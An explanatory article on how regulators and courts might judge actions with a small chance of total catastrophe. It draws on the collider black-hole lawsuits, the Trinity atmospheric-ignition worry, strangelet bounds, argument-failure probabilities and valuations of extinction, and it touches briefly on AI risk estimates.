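# How to judge global-scale actions that carry a small risk of total catastrophe

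## Why ordinary permission rules break down when the damage cannot be repaid

A global-scale action is one that could affect most or all people on Earth if it goes wrong. Examples include a physics experiment at untried energies, a deliberate attempt to cool the planet, the release of an organism that spreads by itself and, on some accounts, the building of very capable AI systems. Most such proposals would probably be harmless, and some would do a great deal of good. A few carry a small chance of total loss, meaning an outcome so bad that nobody could recover from it or compensate anyone for it, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Governments and courts have long-standing rules for allowing or forbidding risky projects, but philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about how many of those rules still work when the worst case is total loss.

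CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Critics feared that the collisions would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the planet instead of evaporating as physicists expected. Some sued. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one suit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and no court had ruled on the substance when the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) analysed, in *The Black Hole Case*, what a judge would have had to decide.

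American courts can halt a project before trial by issuing a preliminary injunction. Under one version of the test, the objectors must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardship tips sharply their way. An injunction against CERN's experiment would have idled thousands of people and delayed enormously expensive work, perhaps for years, but if the critics were right, letting it proceed would have destroyed the Earth. The hardship half of the test therefore favours the objectors whatever the facts, and the ruling depends on whether their questions are serious. A judge, who might hold the hearing ten days after the suit begins, cannot check the physics. The experts cannot easily settle the question either because, as Johnson observes, they tend to have a personal stake, fearing for either their livelihoods or their lives.

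The collider has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but that does not show that permitting it was justified by what people knew beforehand. Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. If the owners let the transport cross without reinforcing the bridge, and the bridge holds, most people would still say they decided badly.

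### Expected loss and what it leans on

The usual starting point for judging a risky project is its expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies has an expected loss of 0.001 deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die has an expected loss of 0.0005 deaths, so anyone who goes by expected loss alone must prefer it. Hansson uses this example to object that some people would choose the first option to avoid a large disaster, and the rule doesn't allow that caution. The conflict between the rule and such caution grows with scale. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected loss of eight deaths, the same as a construction project on which eight workers are certain to die. Few people would treat those two proposals alike, though it is harder to say which should worry a regulator more.

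Judges use the same arithmetic for negligence. Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, someone ought to take a precaution when its burden B is less than the probability P of an accident times the loss L, or B < PL. If a night watchman costs $1,000 and prevents a 1% chance of a $200,000 accident, the expected loss is $2,000 and the owner should hire him. Johnson applied the formula to the collider, first assuming that the loss of everything is infinite. He takes the expected loss to be zero if P is exactly zero, but it is infinite if P is one in a trillion. Physicists had described the danger as "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could fairly describe either probability. A finite value for L would avoid this jump, but the verdict would then depend on which value someone picks.

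Even when a cost-benefit calculation gives a clear answer, a regulator who relies on it is also relying on being able to average over many cases, correct mistakes after they appear, and make whoever causes the harm pay for it.

An authority that licenses thousands of bridges, drugs and factories can accept a few failures because the successes outweigh them. By the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent trials of the same gamble is very likely to be close to the expected value. A regulator can't rely on this averaging for a project that could kill everyone, because one failure would wipe out all the successes too. Repeating the gamble makes matters worse. If a thousand projects are permitted, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of total loss, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Expected loss can still be defended without appealing to repetition.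 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also covers arguments that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms already chooses as if maximising expected utility (value weighted by probability). But those axioms are controversial, and the regulator can no longer use the simpler argument that results even out.

Ordinary safety policy relies a good deal on correcting mistakes after they happen. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many body weights, but the bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the accidents and made the bags safer. After a total catastrophe, nobody would be left to do such a study. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concludes that trial and error is unworkable for such dangers and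 that people must anticipate them and pay to prevent them in advance. The collider lawsuits met the same problem in the rules of evidence. American judges screening expert testimony ask whether a theory can be tested, and the critics' theory could be tested only through "the obliteration of the court, the parties, and the planet", in Johnson's words.

Payment fails even more completely. Liability compensates victims, and the prospect of it makes people careful. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states agreed that the polluter should in principle bear the cost of pollution. After a total loss, there would be no claimant, court or defendant. A slightly smaller disaster would still leave the injurer judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages a court could award. American tort law also awards no damages for death itself. The estate can recover for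 pain suffered beforehand, and relatives can often sue for their own loss, but someone who instantly kills a person without family or loved ones will generally owe nothing. Johnson points out that, taken literally, this rule might count a quick end of the world as no loss at all. People not yet born cannot "buy insurance, sue for damages, or compensate us", as the economist and politician Andrew Leigh put it in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026).

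### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Calculating expected loss also requires a probability, and there may not be one. Decision theorists distinguish three states of knowledge. Under risk, a person knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under deep uncertainty, she may know the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities. Under ignorance, she does not know all the possible outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes the same division but calls the middle state "uncertainty". Some writers use "ignorance" only for a complete lack of probabilities.

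Almost no decisions outside a casino involve risk in the strict sense, where the probabilities are known. In Hansson's view, an analyst who treats a real decision this way is simplifying it, often usefully. The failure rate of a machine part with a long service record is close enough to a known probability. A disaster that has never happened has no such record, so collider safety studies have had to assess its chance indirectly, through theory and astronomical observation. There is also ignorance about what could go wrong. Critics of colliders feared black holes or "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert the rest of the planet, but Bostrom was more troubled by dangers nobody had named. Physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so a proof that every listed disaster is impossible does not rule out unlisted ones.

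Bostrom argues that a decision-maker can act only on the best current estimate of a risk's probability. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physics is now known to rule this out, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what the scientists knew then. On this view, there is always some estimate to use, however rough. Opponents reply that an estimate without any basis should not determine such a large decision. They look to rules that don't use probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

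### Disasters that allow recovery and disasters that do not

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. This definition follows Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 of outcomes that annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord also describes existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's long-term potential.

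Permanence separates these outcomes from the worst events in history. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) plots world population over the last century, and the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on the curve. They were immense disasters for the people they struck, but humanity as a whole recovered. As the economist Leigh puts it, "Most of economics is about recoverable mistakes." In the welfare models he describes, an ordinary catastrophe lowers consumption for a time, while extinction sets every later term to zero.

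It is less clear whether a collapse of civilisation counts. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who calls a collapse permanent needs to explain what would prevent recovery. His definition also includes a world where people live on indefinitely with technology somewhat above today's level but far below what they might have reached. A regulator could reasonably decline to call that a total loss. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the notion means and asks, among other questions, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. For someone deciding on a permit, the uncertainty mostly affects borderline cases, since extinction counts under any of these definitions.

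Irreversibility is also hard to define in borderline cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, remarks that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backwards. When deciding whether to permit an action, it helps to ask what undoing the damage would take. Some damage is physically permanent, like the extinction of a species that left no usable trace. Other damage is reversible only at ruinous cost. Eradicating an organism that had spread over several continents might be possible in principle, but the attempt could bankrupt the people who made it. Some damage reverses too slowly to help anyone now alive, such as warming caused by greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for such cases by counting a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but not enough.

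Irreversible damage need not be catastrophic. Courts routinely handle requests to stop the demolition of historic buildings, even though nobody can truly restore a building once it is demolished. A terrible pandemic may be catastrophic and still leave a society that recovers. Sunstein (2006) therefore proposes separate precautionary principles for the two kinds of harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He also warns that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm, so refusing permission is not automatically the safe choice.

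### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before science has established the harm. Two versions recur throughout the literature. At Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments agreed that when the environment faces serious or irreversible harm, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective protection. A private gathering of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others produced a stronger version in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. The *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

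Under the Rio wording, a government cannot dismiss a threat merely because the science is unfinished. But the wording covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures, and it does not say who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread participants dropped both conditions and specified who bears that burden. They also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and considers the option of not acting at all. They complained that, under existing risk assessment, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove what caused their injuries.

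The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the Wingspread rule as requiring an action's proponent to show safety up to some threshold, whereas previously the opponent had to show danger up to some threshold. Critics have attacked the rule as a demand for certainty that would stop nearly everything, a reading the encyclopedia treats as a misconception. The burden of proof also affects what people find out, because a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise has a reason not to investigate it.

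A standard for permission sets the probability of total loss that the authority will tolerate, the evidence it requires, and who must supply that evidence. Suppose two regulators both tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss. One requires the laboratory to show that the danger is below that figure, and the other requires objectors to show that it is above. If nobody can show either, the first regulator refuses and the second permits, even though both accept the same level of danger. This will be common with disasters that have no precedent, and the burden of proof may then matter more than the tolerated probability.

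How much evidence to require is also a matter of choice. Scientists normally guard most against false alarms, because a mistaken finding leads to errors in later work. An airline that suspects a serious engine defect guards most against missing a real danger, so it delays the flight. But if a court always took the airline's approach and halted any project too complicated for it to understand, frivolous objectors could block such projects. If it declined all such cases, scientists would be the only judges of their own experiments. Johnson finds both results unacceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent complained in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the tolerated probability of catastrophe had been left to the personal criteria of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted.

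Someone setting such a standard first has to estimate the probability of disaster, allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong, and then put a value on the loss. She may be entitled to ignore the most remote possibilities. For the rest, she needs a maximum acceptable probability, or another rule if no probability can be estimated. She also has to consider the dangers of refusing before she decides whether to approve the action, reject it, or allow a trial in stages that she can stop. Then she has to address liability and insurance, and finally whether she has the authority to decide for everyone else. Solar geoengineering, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules and advanced AI test each of these steps.

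## Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened

Suppose a laboratory's safety report tells a regulator that its experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. With no past disasters to compare, she can judge the figure only by the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that she should not adopt one in a billion as her own probability, even if she can find no mistake in the report. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and even a very careful argument probably has a much greater chance than one in a billion of containing a hidden flaw.

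Argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind a safety estimate is itself wrong, fits into a standard formula of probability theory. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the report's argument being sound, and P(X|A) for the probability of X given A. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The laboratory has supplied only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the regulator thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is then just under one in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. Her total should therefore be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the laboratory's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that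 the argument is flawed, so her estimate would barely change if the laboratory refined its own to one in a trillion. Even a proof that the disaster is physically impossible would leave her estimate at about one in a million, because it would set P(X|A) to zero without changing the risk from a flawed argument.

This correction matters only when the reported probability is very small and the stakes are very high. It makes no practical difference to a reported risk of 10%, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire isn't worth analysing. But an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives.

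### How often arguments fail

The regulator now needs a value for P(not A). Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. Based on a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers should be higher still. But physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a report on whether the planet will survive presumably gets more checking than an average paper.

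They then split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer estimating the chance of an asteroid impact takes a theory of gravity, uses it with observed positions and speeds to build a model of the asteroid's path, and calculates from the model. She may have the wrong theory, or the right theory and a model that leaves out a planet, or she may simply slip in the arithmetic. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then:

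P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory or model is "adequate" here if it predicts the relevant features precisely enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is wrong in some respects but adequate for predicting the motion of many asteroids.

Nobody has reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on getting them right. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues think it unlikely that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest one error in a thousand simple calculations as a reasonable figure. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. Audits of working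 spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Most such errors probably don't change a paper's conclusion, so these rates overstate the chance that a safety argument fails. But some errors have serious consequences, as in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

There are no comparable rates for theories and models, only historical cases. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody at the time knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat, so more careful arithmetic would not have helped him.

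### Two objections, and what a second argument adds

If a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, the possibility that the report is wrong will almost always raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, such uncertainty can move an estimate in either direction, but a probability already close to zero has almost no room to fall. Practically any value of P(X|not A), the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is wrong, will be higher than the reported figure and will pull the total up. For an event that experts call almost certain, the same reasoning pulls the probability down.

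This reply shows which way to correct the estimate but not by how much. A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and the second "one in a thousand" in the example was assumed for illustration. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A) in a real case. Much of the disagreement over their method is about that value.

The other objection is that the doubt can never go away, since any new argument might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues accept this but reply that independent arguments can make the doubt much smaller. Suppose a second argument for the experiment's safety also has a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the first. The chance that both fail is then one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in a thousand, argument failure adds only one in a billion to the risk, instead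 of one in a million with the first argument alone.

But the two arguments must be independent. If both rely on one assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together at least that often, and argument failure adds at least one in ten million to the probability of disaster. Five arguments that use the same untested theory support a laboratory's case less than two that share no assumptions. Other teams can also repeat the calculations independently. Ord and colleagues recommend a "red team" to argue that the experiment is dangerous and a "blue team" to assess the risk objectively.

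They also consider that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that the regulator should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% gives her a probability of about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The builders of the first atomic bomb faced this problem with almost no data. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they concluded they needed more experiments to be sure. Hans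 Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The first test of the bomb, codenamed Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a classified report. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it by radiation. They had no measured fusion rate for nitrogen, so they estimated one from the size of the nuclei and compared gains with losses over a range of temperatures. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, though the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose.

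Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and they called further work highly desirable. Physicists did some of that work in the early 1950s, when they measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Nitrogen fused less readily than the three had assumed, so the real margin of safety was wider than they had calculated. The measurement replaced the weakest assumption in their model, but it came several years after the test that had prompted the worry.

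The probability people still quote for the Trinity danger comes from a magazine interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to her text, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Kent looked for such a calculation and could not see how anyone could have made one. The 1946 report compares two rates of energy flow and contains no probability of catastrophe or any result from which to derive one.

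Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and thought it "far, far too large". According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe had written in the 1970s that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. The article gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the number in Buck's text. Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and infers that he probably did say something of the kind. If so, the remark is some evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted in wartime, but not of how likely ignition was. Bethe's "no chance" is better founded, but it refers to P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The fusion rate was still a guess in July 1945, so a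 careful outsider would have had to make some allowance for P(not A), the probability that the argument was unsound.

Nine years later, a model failure led American weapons designers to seriously underestimate the yield of Castle Bravo, a bomb tested in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and it produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

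Castle Bravo's designers were expert physicists who knew their experiment was dangerous, so it is a better guide to collider safety than hospital drug charts are. It is still imperfect, because they were trying to predict a yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Any reaction they had omitted would have had to overcome that margin as well.

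### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The most publicized fear was of a "killer strangelet", a lump of strange matter that would keep growing by absorbing nuclei. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues identified four conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. A positively charged lump would repel other nuclei and sit harmlessly in the wall of the machine. The team knew of no evidence for stable strange matter anywhere in the universe and considered each of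 the other conditions unlikely on theoretical grounds.

They also argued from observation. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. The team estimated that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions readily made killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist in its present form.

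Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this reasoning. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet made in the collision might keep moving very fast and break up against other nuclei before it could do any harm. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. The collisions that the Moon has survived could therefore be less dangerous than those in the collider.

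Dar and colleagues looked at the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide nearly head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would stay in the surrounding gas, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. Dar and colleagues used this to put an upper limit on the probability of a disaster of 1 in 500 million per year of running RHIC, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

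Jaffe and colleagues calculated several limits from the Moon's survival, depending on which natural collisions they considered similar enough to those at RHIC. The figures below, which Kent lists, cover the collider's whole ten-year run.

| Natural collisions taken as a fair copy | Limit in the first version | Limit after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energies of an earlier accelerator | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
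| Iron on iron, at RHIC's own energies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at the earlier accelerator's energies | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

In the first version the team described the second and third limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. The team withdrew the description and refined the calculation, which improved each limit tenfold. It said it was not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable, and it now relied mainly on the theoretical arguments. As Kent understood it, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

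### Upper bounds are not estimates

The figures in the table are all upper bounds, not estimates of the risk. Each is a level that the risk probably doesn't exceed, given certain evidence and assumptions. The actual risk may be far lower, and it is exactly zero if current physics is right. Compton's three in a million, by contrast, was supposed to be an estimate of the risk itself.

People misread bounds in both directions. A newspaper that reports "scientists find a 1 in 100,000 chance of doomsday" treats an upper limit as an estimate and makes the collider sound more dangerous than anyone believes it is. Dar and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At the limit they had derived, a run that long would produce one killer strangelet on average, which means about a 63% chance of at least one.

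The lunar bounds are also weaker than they look. They are set at the level of strangelet risk where the Moon would have suffered one fatal collision on average during its lifetime. Even at that level, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so its existence is no clear evidence against a risk as high as the bound. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher. Kent advises asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were equal to the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, and the case for safety needs further support.

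Each bound also depends on assumptions about a substance nobody has seen. Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) looked for ways the bounds could fail in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon provides no useful limit. The supernova argument fails if strangelets decay after, say, a second, long enough to do damage on Earth but far too short to reach a new star. It also assumes that strangelets moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light survive collisions with hydrogen. If they survive only up to a tenth of that speed, the bound becomes a thousand times weaker by Dar and colleagues' formula, about 1 in 50,000 over ten years.

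Ord and colleagues counted around thirty steps in the supernova argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, far larger than the bound it supports on the probability of disaster.

Jaffe and colleagues answered this kind of criticism by arguing that sufficiently strange physics could defeat any bound, but that the assumptions needed to do so don't make a killer strangelet more likely. This seems right, and it is an argument for a low P(X|not A), because all four conditions for a disaster still have to hold even if the supernova argument fails. But Kent pointed out that the theory and the observations are not fully independent, since the bounds use theoretical assumptions. Some surprising property of strange matter might undermine both.

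### The Large Hadron Collider's layers of argument

When CERN prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, most of the worry was about black holes. Ord and colleagues praise the structure of a safety analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which makes three arguments, with the second and third each covering the possibility that the one before it fails. Several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that is wrong too, and stable black holes can be neutral, then either they would take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy white dwarfs and neutron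 stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small can only be P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, because nobody can be that confident of not having made a mistake.

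Ord and colleagues supposed, purely as an illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument, and they concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word.

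A defender of the collider could try to supply that argument, since a disaster would require the machine to produce a black hole and all three layers to fail. But someone would have to work this through, and that would take expertise beyond theoretical physics.

### Why our own survival proves little

Arguments from cosmic rays have another weakness, which concerns the observer. One of the dangers considered for RHIC was vacuum decay. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues therefore put the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

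But if one of those collisions had destroyed our surroundings, nobody would be here to count them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find that their own planet has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is. Even if a typical region were sterilised every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would still look back on a long and lucky history. This is an observation selection effect, because only those spared by the disaster can examine the evidence. According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed and fixed this gap in its safety case.

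Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the problem by using evidence that people could have observed whether or not a disaster had happened. If Mars or Jupiter had collapsed into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, astronomers on Earth might well have survived to detect it. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has done so in 4.6 billion years. Planets around other stars still block some of their stars' light when they pass in front of them, and many stars more than ten billion years old are still shining.

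This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the destruction would reach us at the same time as the light that revealed it. They instead use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most regions would be destroyed before late planets could form, and observers would usually find themselves on early ones. The Earth formed late enough to rule out, with 99.9% confidence, an average of more than about one such catastrophe per billion years. From Jaffe and colleagues' work, they infer that natural collisions would trigger disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

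Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that the reasoning from the Earth's age contains a fundamental error. If planets are at risk only once they exist, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years, so the date of formation provides no information about the danger. This objection is good for asteroids or strangelets but much weaker for vacuum decay, which would wipe out a region before its planets formed as well as afterwards. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the date of formation only for vacuum decay. Kent's other criticism is harder to answer. He says that, on the most cautious assumptions, Jaffe and colleagues had shown only that accelerators are ten times less dangerous than nature, not a thousand times, which would make the limit one in ten billion per year.

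### What expert judgement can add

Rough equivalents of collider experiments have occurred in nature for billions of years, but there is no natural equivalent of releasing laboratory-designed microbes or building advanced AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limits do not apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology. For those, a regulator usually has to ask specialists for probability estimates, a practice known as expert elicitation.

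*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends estimating probabilities from expert judgement by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to derive them from experts' qualitative judgements. When people must choose between options that include doing nothing, they have nothing better to work with.

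Much of the formula also depends on expert judgment, because P(not A) and P(X|not A) cannot be measured. Asking experts for the two separately is more informative than asking for one overall probability of catastrophe, because it shows whether they disagree about how reliable the safety argument is or about what would happen if it failed. Their answers can then guide further research, as doubts about nitrogen led to the measurements at Oak Ridge.

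But elicitation cannot turn opinions into frequencies. There can be good grounds for a very small probability, as in a lottery, where everyone knows how the draw works and how many tickets there are. An expert who says "one in a billion" about an unprecedented disaster has no such known mechanism and no record of similar forecasts to score. Asking fifty experts may not help much if they all learned the same theory. If someone had polled Kelvin's contemporaries on the age of the Earth, none of them could have allowed for radioactivity. A number can also gain authority just by being repeated, as Compton's did.

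Experts' estimates of the probability of disaster from AI raise a different problem, because they are not small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the claimed probabilities as "very far from tiny". If an expert puts the chance at 10%, a flaw in her reasoning could mean that the true risk is much lower or that it is higher, so the correction could go either way, unlike the one-sided correction for collider reports. A regulator who doubts the expert's estimate may reasonably reduce it, but she would need to be very confident that the expert is wrong to bring it near one in a million. If she gives the expert's reasoning even a 1% chance of being right, that alone leaves her with a probability of one in a thousand.

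## Putting a value on the loss of everything

Once the regulator has a probability of disaster, she needs to decide how large the loss would be. The simplest measure is the number of people alive today. Extinction would kill about eight billion of them, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths.

Governments weigh deaths against a project's benefits using the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people will each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American policymakers use roughly this figure. At that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, costs $80 billion. People in poorer countries could pay far less for safety, but a regulator deciding for everyone may not want to count their lives for less.

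*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this arithmetic to AI. It values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, provided the spending lowers the risk enough. In most of the cases Jones modelled, at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is a little under $1 million per expected death, a tenth of the official value of a life, so the Covid precedent supports a smaller sum than the arithmetic does.

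The value of a statistical life, around $10 million, is estimated from small risks that people run separately. It cannot hold for large risks, because most people could not pay $10 million to escape certain death. It also leaves out the loss of everything else, because someone who buys a safer car expects her family, her country and her unfinished work to outlast her if she dies anyway.

### The people who would never live

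*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of extinction risk, opens with the remark that "we had better not all die on the same day". Extinction would kill everyone alive, end human history and heritage, and prevent any future generations from existing.

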